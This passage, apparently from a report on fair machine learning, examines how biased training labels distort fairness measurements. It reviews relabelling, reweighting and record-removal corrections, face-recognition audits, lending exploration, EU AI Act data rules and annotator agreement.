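| | People who should not get a callback | Number of these the model selects | False positive rate |
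|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, original labels | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Older, original labels | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 0.375 |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The correction changes 40 labels. Twenty younger people had received callbacks they did not deserve. The model had selected 15 of them, and those selections now count as mistakes. Employers had refused callbacks to 20 older people who deserved them. The model had selected 15 of these people too, and those selections no longer count as mistakes. The gap between the groups rises from 0.10 to 0.3125, although the model's decisions are the same.

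Correcting labels can also shrink a gap. If the model had selected none of those 40 people, the corrected rates would be 30 out of 120 and 20 out of 80, both 0.25. A developer who knows only that some labels are wrong therefore cannot tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

### Measuring bias with fictitious applicants

In ordinary hiring records, younger applicants may get more callbacks because employers are prejudiced or because those applicants are better qualified. An audit study can separate these explanations. Researchers send employers fictitious applications and randomly vary a characteristic such as age, so that qualifications are the same on average in every group. Any difference in callbacks between the groups must then come from how employers respond to age.

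Sariola and colleagues used data from an audit study that Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) describe in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* Researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups and had usable records for about 39,000 applicants. Employers called back 19 per cent of the younger applicants and 14 per cent of the older ones.

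Without discrimination, younger and older applicants should have about equal callback rates. Based on the published counts, moving callbacks from 408 younger applicants to 408 older ones would equalise the rates and change about 2 per cent of all labels.

However, the experiment shows only the gap between the callback rates, not what the rates should be. Swapping labels keeps the total number of callbacks the same, which makes sense if employers have a fixed number of interviews to offer. If they had room to interview more people but turned older applicants away, the right correction would be to change about 1,190 older applicants' labels from rejection to callback and leave the younger applicants' labels unchanged.

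The difference in callbacks may not measure prejudice exactly either. In *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique* (2016), Neumark and colleagues warn that older workers probably vary more in ways that a résumé does not reveal. Employers who expect this may treat older and younger applicants differently even if they think the two groups are equally good on average. After correcting for such problems, they still found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, but much weaker evidence of discrimination against older men. A repair based on the uncorrected difference may therefore change too many labels.

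### Choosing which labels to change

Relabelling by rank, as Kamiran and Calders do it, would swap the same number of labels but choose borderline cases. Sariola and colleagues try to find the people whose age made the most difference:

1. They train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the rest of the résumé.
2. They use it to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one, with everything else the same. The difference is the estimated effect of age.
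3. They take the younger applicant with a callback for whom this effect is largest and change the label to "no callback". They also change one rejected older applicant's label to "callback".
4. They repeat the third step until both groups have the same callback rate.

Suppose the model gives two younger applicants each a 25 per cent chance of a callback. If they were older, the first applicant's chance would fall to 12 per cent and the second's to 22 per cent. The first would lose her callback before the second, because her age seems to have helped her more.

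By the same reasoning, the method should pick the rejected older applicants whom age harmed most. But the printed algorithm picks those with the *smallest* estimated effect, both in the preprint and in the version that Sariola and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026. This may be a misprint. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the callbacks went to the older applicants whom age had harmed least.

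The estimates are also likely to be rough. A random forest trained on the original data had an AUC of only 0.576, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that can barely predict who gets a callback probably cannot estimate very precisely how age changed each person's chances.

### What the repaired labels showed

Sariola and colleagues compared their repair with a common correction that randomly deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until the callback rates match. Each model selected the top 16 per cent of applicants in the test data, the same share that employers had called back. The table gives the random forest's false positive rate for younger applicants minus its rate for older ones. The published version has the same figures as the preprint.

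| Training data | Test labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.038 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −0.031 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

Equalising callback rates by deleting records seemed to overcorrect slightly in favour of older applicants when judged on the original labels, but a bias towards younger applicants remained when judged on repaired labels. The deletion had balanced the totals without changing the individual labels, which still included callbacks for weak younger applicants and rejections of strong older ones. Repairing the training labels as well cut the gap by 60 per cent, from 0.042 to 0.017, and lowered the AUC by about one percentage point.

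A neural network had larger gaps. After equalisation, its gap on repaired labels was 0.095, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10 per cent. Sariola and colleagues also roughly doubled the discrimination in the data by deleting older applicants who had received callbacks. The random forest's gap after equalisation was then −0.038 on the original labels and 0.133 on repaired ones. Repairing the training labels reduced the gap on repaired labels to 0.049.

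These reversals are larger than the described method can explain. The 408 swaps would affect 3.6 per cent of the younger applicants labelled "no callback" after the repair and 1.9 per cent of the older ones. Even if the model had selected every relabelled applicant, the gap could have moved by at most about 0.055, but the reported change is 0.073. With doubled discrimination, the limit is about 0.11 and the reported change is 0.171. The repair may have changed more labels than necessary, or something else may have differed between the tests. A smaller reversal could occur within these limits only if the model had selected most of the relabelled applicants.

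The comparison also lacks the untreated model's gap on repaired labels. If that gap was well above 0.042, equalising callback rates reduced discrimination, even if it did not remove it.

In another test, Sariola and colleagues made the two groups of applicants differ, as they often do in real records. Employers preferred people who listed Spanish, so the researchers resampled the data until 90 per cent of younger applicants and only 10 per cent of older ones listed it. After equalisation, the random forest's gap was about −0.08 on the original labels and 0.145 on the repaired ones. The neural network's gaps were −0.11 and 0.27.

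These are the most dramatic results, but the repair is hardest to justify here. It continues until both groups have the same callback rate, which is reasonable if their qualifications are the same. But when far more of the younger applicants have a skill employers want, a fair employer might well call back more of them. Some of the measured discrimination may therefore come from the repair itself.

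The success of the repaired training data is uncertain for a different reason. The same procedure produced both the training and test labels, so a model that learned the procedure's mistakes would score higher for repeating them. An independent check would require knowing which applicants were truly qualified. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that an audit study cannot reveal this, and because the applicants are fictitious, there is no job performance to measure.

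Few other fields have such data. Researchers can easily invent job applicants because employers routinely answer written applications from strangers. They would find it much harder to invent a borrower who repays a loan over five years, or a welfare claimant whose home an investigator can visit.

### Removing suspect records

Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, look for biased labels without an experiment. They train a model on all the records and invent pairs of people who are identical except for a protected attribute. When the model's predictions for the two differ, they assume the less certain prediction is the unfair one. They then estimate how much each training record contributed to these unfair predictions. They remove the most influential records in small batches, retraining the model each time, until the share of pairs with different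 predictions stops falling.

One example has seven past loan decisions, including a bank's refusal of a Black applicant with a high income. A model trained on all seven treated the two applicants differently in 181 of 700 invented pairs. When trained without the suspicious refusal, it did so in only one pair. But the record ranked next most biased was a loan to a Black applicant with an even higher income, and removing that as well raised the share of such pairs to 16 per cent. A record can strongly influence unfair predictions without being unfair itself.

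Verma and colleagues ran eight experiments on six real datasets, with 240 versions of a neural network for each method. When they chose the least discriminatory version each time, their method treated no pairs differently, while models trained on the full data treated an average of 4.7 per cent of pairs differently. Deleting the protected attribute necessarily matched their method's result, because the people in each pair differed only in that attribute. Both methods also had the same average selection-rate gap, 13 percentage points. When the researchers allowed the people in a pair to differ slightly in income or other numerical features, their method treated 0.65 per cent of pairs differently and deletion treated 1.2 per cent differently.

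The method also appeared to improve accuracy, from 81 to 87 per cent in the first set of experiments, but Verma and colleagues had used it to remove suspect records from the test data too. In one comparison, their most accurate model predicted which defendants would reoffend with 100 per cent accuracy, against 77 per cent for a model trained on the full data. Nobody can predict reoffending that well, so the cleaning probably removed many cases that did not fit the model's pattern, whether or not their labels were biased.

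### Reweighting towards an assumed truth

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, keep every record and label but change how much weight each record gets in training. They assume that unbiased labels exist and satisfy a chosen measure of fairness, such as equal selection rates. They also assume that whoever assigned the biased labels tried to be accurate, so those labels are as close to the unbiased ones as the amount of bias allows.

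Under these assumptions, the correct weights have a simple form. For equal selection rates, records from a group get the weights

favourable label: e^λ ÷ (1 + e^λ)  unfavourable label: 1 ÷ (1 + e^λ)

where λ measures how much bias there is to correct. If λ is 0, both weights are 0.5. If λ is 0.7, they are about 0.67 and 0.33, so a favourable record counts twice as much as an unfavourable one. The algorithm starts at 0, trains a model, raises λ for any group that the model selects too rarely, and trains again. Kamiran and Calders calculate their weights once from the training data, whereas this method keeps adjusting them until the model's own decisions satisfy the measure.

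Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the unbiased labels, except for a change in how much different kinds of people count. How useful the proof is depends on its assumptions, which cannot be confirmed from the biased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves related results for other kinds of bias.

In a test on crime data from US communities, equalising selection rates between racial groups raised the error rate from 11.62 to 30.06 per cent. About 30 per cent of the communities were labelled "high crime", so a model that called every community low-crime would have made about as many errors. The correction therefore made the model nearly useless if the labels were right, but if they were as biased as the method assumes, the error rate is a poor measure of the model's quality.

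Jiang and Nachum therefore also ran a test in which they knew the correct labels. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2". They then reweighted the data so that the model would predict "2" about 10 per cent of the time, the correct rate.

| Training method | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
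| Biased labels, reweighted | 96.16% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

Reweighting recovered more than four-fifths of the lost accuracy. This is better evidence than Sariola and colleagues or Verma and colleagues have for their repairs, because the test labels did not depend on the method. But the task was also much easier, because the researchers gave the algorithm the correct rate, which an employer would not know, and because a mislabeled picture of a 7 still looks like a 7.

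### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Kamiran and Calders proved that closing a gap between groups reduces accuracy, if accuracy means agreement with the original labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) object to that definition in *Unlocking Fairness* because researchers assume the labels are biased when they design a correction, then treat the same labels as the truth when they test it.

For the ten job applicants in the earlier example, closing the gap lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points by that definition. But if prejudice caused the two decisions that relabelling changed, the same correction raises accuracy on the true labels by 20 points, because a model that copies the original decisions is right about only eight applicants and the corrected model is right about all ten.

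To test the argument, Wick and colleagues simulated data with biased and unbiased labels. They also used the Compas records of US defendants, treating the recorded reoffending as true and then adding bias to it. Fairer models were sometimes less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate against the unbiased ones, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias.

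Most of these tests assume that the true labels are unrelated to the protected attribute, a view known as "we're all equal". Wick and colleagues also tested the Compas data without this assumption. Enforcing equal selection rates then reduced accuracy even on the labels they treated as true, until they had added enough bias that the benefit of correcting it outweighed the harm. The trade-off can therefore disappear if the groups are truly alike, or if prejudice in the labels is large compared with the real difference between the groups.

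Some evidence comes from real decisions. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, describe a collection of student records labelled with both the students' actual results and guesses by people who turned out to be biased against men. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, trained models on the guesses for 856 students. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on other guesses but more accurate when tested on the actual results. The correction methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the actual results. Because these labels did not come from a simulation or a repair method, this is strong evidence that biased test data can create the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But it comes from one small dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

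In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) used larger student datasets in which men and women had nearly the same results. They added bias against men to the training data and tested eight corrections on both biased and unbiased data. When they lowered men's marks, relabelling looked good on the biased test data but produced inaccurate predictions on the unbiased data. Two methods that change a finished model's least certain decisions did best on the unbiased data, although they looked poor on the biased data.

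The ranking changed when Legast and colleagues left the labels alone and removed records of men who had passed and women who had failed. Reweighting then improved both fairness and accuracy on the unbiased data, while relabelling created a bias against women. *How to be fair?* (2024) attributes this to reweighting's implicit assumption that the fault lies in the choice of records, not in their labels. The best correction can look like one of the worst when tested on biased data, so a developer who has no other data could easily choose the wrong method.

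## Collecting more representative data

The corrections described so far edit or reweight records a developer already has. New data can add information that those records lack, but collecting it costs money, so the developer needs to know which kind to collect. Adding more people, adding more facts about each person and changing the model solve different problems.

### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

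*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) tells these problems apart by splitting each group's prediction error into three parts. Suppose a lender could draw many sets of past borrowers from the same population and train a model on each.

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, and no model can predict which of them will default.
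- **Bias**, in a narrow statistical sense, is the error that arises when the models' typical prediction differs from that of the best rule. A model that assumes risk falls steadily with income will make such errors about a group in which risk falls only above a certain income.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because the prediction for the same person changes from one training set to another.

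Each group's error is the sum of its three parts, so the gap between groups A and B is

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the parts need weights before they add up. Variance, for example, counts as negative wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because a prediction that differs from a wrong one is right. The table gives invented figures for the lender, with the weights already applied.

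| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | What could reduce the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 11% | 3 points | Features that say more about group B |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 point | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 7% | 5 points | More records from group B |
| Total | 12% | 21% | 9 points | |

More records from group B would help this lender most, but with diminishing returns. A group's error usually follows a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records, δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, α sets the size of the rest, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as n grows. If β is 0.5, the lender needs four times as many records to halve group B's variance, and sixteen times as many to cut it from 7 per cent to just below group A's level.

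Collecting more records can't remove the 3 points of noise. The best possible rule has no bias or variance, so its gap is all noise. Without new features, the lender can close that gap only by making some people's predictions less accurate than they could be. Chen and colleagues consider this unjustifiable in medicine, where some corrections would randomly change the severity scores of patients in the better-served group.

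A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on random samples of the data, and the value of more records by training on increasingly large samples and extrapolating the results. Separating noise from bias is much harder. But two models that use the same features are subject to the same noise, so if one has a smaller gap, the difference must come from bias or variance.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8 per cent of high-earning women and 38.8 per cent of high-earning men. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between women's and men's false negative rates shrank by 40 per cent, and they estimated that it would settle at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data.

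More data would hardly change the gap in the false positive rate. The gap was about 8 points, to men's disadvantage, and the estimate for unlimited data was also about 8. Men's incomes seem to be harder to predict from these features. One method put the unavoidable error between 10 and 19 per cent for men and between 4 and 7 per cent for women.

Chen and colleagues also looked for occupations in which the model did especially badly. Among executives and managers, it missed 41 per cent of high-earning women but only 16 per cent of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54 per cent of high-earning women and 46 per cent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which could reveal differences in pay among them, but they did not try it.

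A second test shows that a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how well a model works for it. The test used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up 3.4 per cent of the data and white patients made up 70.8 per cent. Black patients had a very different error rate from Hispanic patients, although almost the same proportion of each group died. The differences were larger within some illnesses. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups.

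In a third test, on book reviews, predicted ratings were less accurate for books by women, and the fitted curves suggested that more reviews of those books could eliminate the gap. Chen and colleagues projected this from existing records, as they did the estimates for unlimited data, without collecting new ones. They also assumed that the labels were correct, which more records of the same kind cannot ensure.

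### An experiment with 400 engineers

Better data might make little difference if careless or prejudiced programmers introduce bias. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this by giving about 400 machine learning engineers the same job under different conditions. Most were taking a machine learning course at a large research university, where the job was a graded assignment. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of almost four years' experience.

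Each engineer had to write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application. The training data came from an international survey of adult skills run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 other people whose scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions. Some test cases were pairs of candidates identical except for gender, so any difference between their predicted scores had to come from the program's use of gender.

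The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group received representative data.
- A comparison group received data with a realistic fault in the selection of people.
- A third group received the faulty data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth group received the faulty data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for a badly selected sample.

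Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) preregistered plan, also called *Biased Programmers?*, describes the faulty data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who conformed to stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. The recorded scores were correct, but the selection of people was biased against women.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Engineers with representative data produced less biased programs. Two-thirds of the benefit came directly from the data, and the other third came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with better data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to incentives, which for the students among them included randomly assigned pass marks and amounts of extra credit. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that an hour of work achieves more with good data, so people are willing to work longer. If so, a company that compares two datasets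 by running the same finished program on both will underestimate the value of the better one.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance. A programmer who checks the code more carefully may make fewer erratic predictions and still underestimate women on average, because checking the code does not add the people missing from the data.

Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group's programs were worse overall than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the guide is weaker evidence than the other results because understanding was not randomly assigned. Those engineers may have been better programmers to begin with.

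Female engineers, minority engineers and those who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers did not write less biased programs than other engineers. But two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. A company could therefore gain from a mixed team even if no member was less biased than the others.

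The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the data caused the bias. It is weaker evidence about how much of the bias in working systems comes from data rather than programmers, because the researchers decided how faulty to make the data. With a milder fault, the programmers' share would have been larger. The published summary also gives no figure for the total reduction in bias, so the one-third share describes how the benefit was divided but not how big it was. In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, an account of the work for MIT, Klein (2020) states the conclusion a little more cautiously, saying that both data and programmers mattered, because data, effort and incentives reinforced one another.

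### Face analysis after the first audit

The *Gender Shades* audit publicly reported that face analysis products often misclassified darker-skinned women, which gave the products' makers a reason to improve their data. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

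| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three of the original companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while the rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already close to zero, barely changed. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies did not have to make the products worse for one group to improve them for another. One would expect this result if the original gap came from variance or bias rather than noise.

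The companies could not have trained on the photographs used in the audit because they did not have them. But they could have built a similar set from the published description, and Raji and Buolamwini warn that the new versions of their software might do less well on other faces. In its own test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 16.97 per cent in the follow-up audit, because it counted only predictions in which the software was at least 99 per cent confident.

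IBM and Microsoft attributed their improvements largely to more diverse training data, but neither disclosed enough to separate the effect of the data from the effect of other changes. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public criticism helped, although nobody knows how Amazon's and Kairos's products had performed a year earlier.

Sorting faces into men and women is also easier than recognising a particular person. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that most were more accurate for some groups than for others. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake two Asian or two African American people for the same person than two White people. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this problem with Asian faces. Their developers may have trained them on more Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the training data.

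On its *FRTE Demographics* page, NIST still publishes error rates by age, sex and race for the algorithms it tests. Singal (September 2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the latest results had changed the ranking of the best algorithms but that the differences between groups remained. Progress has been clearer in age-estimation software, where the newest algorithms had smaller differences between groups and lower average errors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

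Better training data cannot correct careless use of the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to false matches in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant.

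### Why missing people matter more in some data

These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, in which removing most of a disadvantaged group from tables of data usually did little harm. One reason is that a model has less to learn from a table. A table of loan applications might have 20 columns whose meaning is already clear, so a fairly simple model can learn from a few hundred people, and its variance soon becomes small. As noted earlier, what it learns from group A may also hold for group B.

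An image model must learn from thousands of pixels which patterns matter. Patterns that distinguish men from women among lighter-skinned Europeans may not do so in other populations, and the model can learn this only if its training data includes their faces. The task also matters, not just the type of data. In the *WIDER-FAIR* tests, leaving out an ethnic group usually had little effect on a model that only had to find faces, perhaps because eyes and mouths are similar enough across groups for this task.

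The other reason is that Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, whereas the faulty data in the engineers' experiment left out particular kinds of people. Suppose 1,000 women have an average mathematics score of 250, with half scoring 280 and half 220. If a developer loses 800 of their records at random, the average of the remaining 200 will probably still be within about 4 points of 250. If the developer instead loses 400 of the 500 high scorers, 600 records remain, but their average is

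(100 × 280 + 500 × 220) ÷ 600 = 230

The second dataset has three times as many women but a much larger error. Collecting more records from the same source would not help, because the high scorers would still be missing. Counting the women in a dataset would not reveal this problem, so a developer needs to compare them with women outside it. A developer who wants more records from a neglected group should therefore draw them from everyone in the group whom the system will judge, not only those who are easiest to reach.

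### Learning about people who were refused

The people hardest to collect data on are often those whom an earlier decision excluded. To fill the gap that selective labels leave, a lender can approve some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. Researchers call this exploration.

The lender in the first section's table refused 400 of its 2,000 applicants, of whom 240 would have defaulted and 160 would have repaid. It earns £300 from a loan that is repaid and loses £700 on a default, so approving all 400 would cost

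240 × £700 − 160 × £300 = £120,000

or £300 per person. If it approved one in ten at random, it would expect to lose £12,000, about 3 per cent of the £350,000 it makes on its other loans. In training, it could count each of these 40 people as ten, so that they stood for everyone it had refused. The model would then learn from a fair sample of all applicants instead of only from those the old model liked.

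Forty people are too few for a precise estimate. About 30 of them would come from group B, and an estimate of the share of refused people in that group who would repay would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. The weights increase the error, since one unusual borrower counts as ten.

The lender can learn more cheaply by concentrating on people just above the threshold. Suppose the refused applicants include 60 seasonal workers like those in the earlier example, whose chance of default is 10 per cent but whom the model puts at 35 per cent. If the lender approves 30 of them and the model is right, it can expect to lose only £50 on each, or £1,500 in total. At the true default rate, three would default on average and the lender would make an expected profit of £6,000. If the risk really were 35 per cent, there would be only about one chance in 500 of seeing three defaults or fewer,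 so that result would be convincing evidence that the model overestimates these workers' risk. But the trial would not test the model on people with much higher scores, some of whom it may have misjudged even more badly.

Exploration can harm borrowers as well as lenders, since a borrower who defaults may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. A court that released defendants at random to improve its data would put other people at risk. To learn about welfare claimants whom nobody suspects of fraud, an agency has to investigate some of them, as Amsterdam's proposed random checks would do, and this burdens honest claimants. A hospital can usually explore at less risk by offering a blood test to patients who would not normally get one. Each approach also treats some similar people differently by chance, at least while the trial lasts.

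Inconsistent past decisions sometimes serve as an accidental trial. If a lender assigns applications at random to a strict loan officer and a lenient one, the lenient officer will approve some people whom the strict one would have refused, and the records will show whether they repaid. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) develops a theory in which this inconsistency makes the training data more informative. Under some conditions, a model trained on the data can remove the human decision-makers' biases. If every officer refuses the same people, the records can't show whether those people would have repaid, and the lender has to run its own trial to find out.

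### Consent and the law

People may have good reasons not to appear in a more representative dataset. After the *Gender Shades* audit, IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under licences allowing reuse. Raji and Buolamwini point out that those people had not consented to the use of their faces in recognition research. A group that a model recognises poorly may also gain little from better recognition if the model's main users are police.

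In November 2025, Sony's research division released a set of about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries. It paid the participants, obtained their consent and let them withdraw their pictures later. The set is for testing models for bias. Training a large image model takes far more pictures, and collecting millions of them on the same terms would be very expensive.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include most software for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness or deciding who receives public benefits. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check it for likely biases and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The act sets no minimum share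 for any group. That is sensible, because a group's share of the data is only loosely related to a model's errors, but it leaves developers and regulators to argue about what "sufficiently" means. A lender with records only of people it approved would find it difficult to show that its data is representative enough.

These duties were originally due to apply to such systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

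A developer cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but EU data protection law restricts the use of information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the EU AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use such information to detect and correct bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be adequate. They must limit access to it, may not pass it on to other organisations, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends. Deletion protects the people in the data, but a developer who wants to check years later whether the correction still works may have to collect the information again.

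## Whether curated data makes decisions more consistent

Employers and public agencies often hope that better data will make decisions more consistent as well as less biased. Human decisions can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another judge in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. The same person's judgments can also vary. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that when software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days, their answers differed by 71 per cent on average.

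A model trained on thousands of officials' decisions tends towards the average decision for each kind of case, so one official's bad mood or unusual severity has little effect on its scores. Once training ends, it also gives identical files the same score.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Suppose five loan officers score the creditworthiness of two applicants who both deserve 60 points. Each officer's scores vary at random, and all five mark down applicants from group B by about 10 points.

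| Officer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant from group A | 52 | 66 | 60 | 57 | 65 | 60 |
| Applicant from group B | 41 | 58 | 50 | 46 | 55 | 50 |

The lender approves anyone with at least 55 points. If it assigns officers at random, the applicant from group A has an 80 per cent chance of a loan and the applicant from group B has a 40 per cent chance. If it uses the average score instead, it always approves the applicant from group A and always refuses the applicant from group B. Averaging removes the random variation but keeps the officers' shared prejudice, and the gap in the applicants' chances grows from 40 percentage points to 100.

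If only one officer had marked group B down by 10 points, the average would have fallen by 2 points and both applicants would have received loans. Averaging therefore protects people from a prejudice when few decision-makers hold it, but not when most do.

### A test on bail decisions

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether a model could improve on judges' bail decisions. They used records of about 555,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model to predict who would miss a court date if released.

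The labels covered only defendants whom judges had released, but the courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released more people than others. The researchers could therefore start with the people lenient judges had released and have the model jail the riskiest until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They then compared the results with those of the stricter judges, who had seen similar defendants.

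"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that its model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed dates. A second model, trained only to predict the judges' own decisions, also did better than the judges. This is good evidence for averaging judges' decisions, because departing from their usual pattern seems to have made their decisions worse overall.

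These results come from simulations, not from a court that used the model. The estimated drop in jailing also depends on assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges detained. Judges may have aims other than court attendance, such as keeping a parent at home. The main model learned from outcomes, so its advantage came partly from a better label, not just from consistency.

### Getting people to agree on labels

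When no outcome is available, people have to supply the labels. Curators usually write criteria for each label and ask two or more annotators to label every case independently. A more senior person then settles any disagreements (adjudication). If the same disagreement keeps arising, the curators revise the criteria.

To measure progress, they need to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two caseworkers each mark 20 of the same 100 welfare applications as worth investigating, and they agree on 84 of the 100. Marking at random at the same rates, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

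kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The caseworkers' 84 per cent agreement looks good, but at least one of them marked 28 applications, and both marked only 12 of those.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from tobacco companies, which researchers use to test software that sorts documents into 16 types. The dataset's compilers never published criteria for its labels. Larson and Leach wrote definitions, checked every page, and judged about 10.5 per cent of the labels to be wrong, with rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. After they corrected the labels and several other faults, the 13 models they retrained were 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate.

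The best published model agrees with the original labels 98.8 per cent of the time. If the test pages have the usual share of errors, the model must repeat the label's mistake on at least 9.3 per cent of the pages. Some of the answers may have been in its training data, since about a third of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate there. But models also learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as prejudice in hiring labels, so software that searches for labels a model rates as improbable is likely to miss them.

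Annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Suppose ten annotators decide whether a five-year career gap should count against a job applicant. Seven say yes, while the three who have left work to care for a relative say no. If the curator records the majority view, the model will learn that such gaps always count against applicants. Stricter criteria could produce perfect agreement, but only because the person who wrote them would have already decided the question.

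A curator can instead record the 70–30 split as the label, or model each annotator separately and choose whose views to count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) tried the second approach on abusive online comments. When practitioners chose the mix of annotators, the resulting panels changed 14 per cent of the software's decisions.

### When automated cleaning widens gaps

Many organisations have too many records to check by hand, so they use software to find and repair faults. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested common techniques on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. The researchers filled in missing values, replaced outliers (unusually high or low numbers) with typical ones, and reversed labels that were implausible according to another model's predictions.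 They trained and tested 26,400 models.

The table gives the percentage of tests in which cleaning significantly widened or narrowed the gap between two groups, such as men and women. Precision is the share of a model's favourable predictions that are correct.

| Fault repaired | Precision gap wider | Precision gap narrower | True positive rate gap wider | True positive rate gap narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
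| Missing values | 22.2 | 30.6 | 37.0 | 14.8 |
| Outliers | 23.8 | 14.8 | 48.7 | 3.7 |
| Suspect labels | 47.6 | 33.3 | 4.8 | 81.0 |

Cleaning the data was more likely to widen gaps between groups than to narrow them, but the effect depended on the type of error and the fairness measure. Repairing labels usually helped qualified people in the disadvantaged group get a favourable prediction, but it often widened the gap in precision between groups. It also improved accuracy in 62 per cent of tests, while replacing outliers reduced accuracy in 48 per cent.

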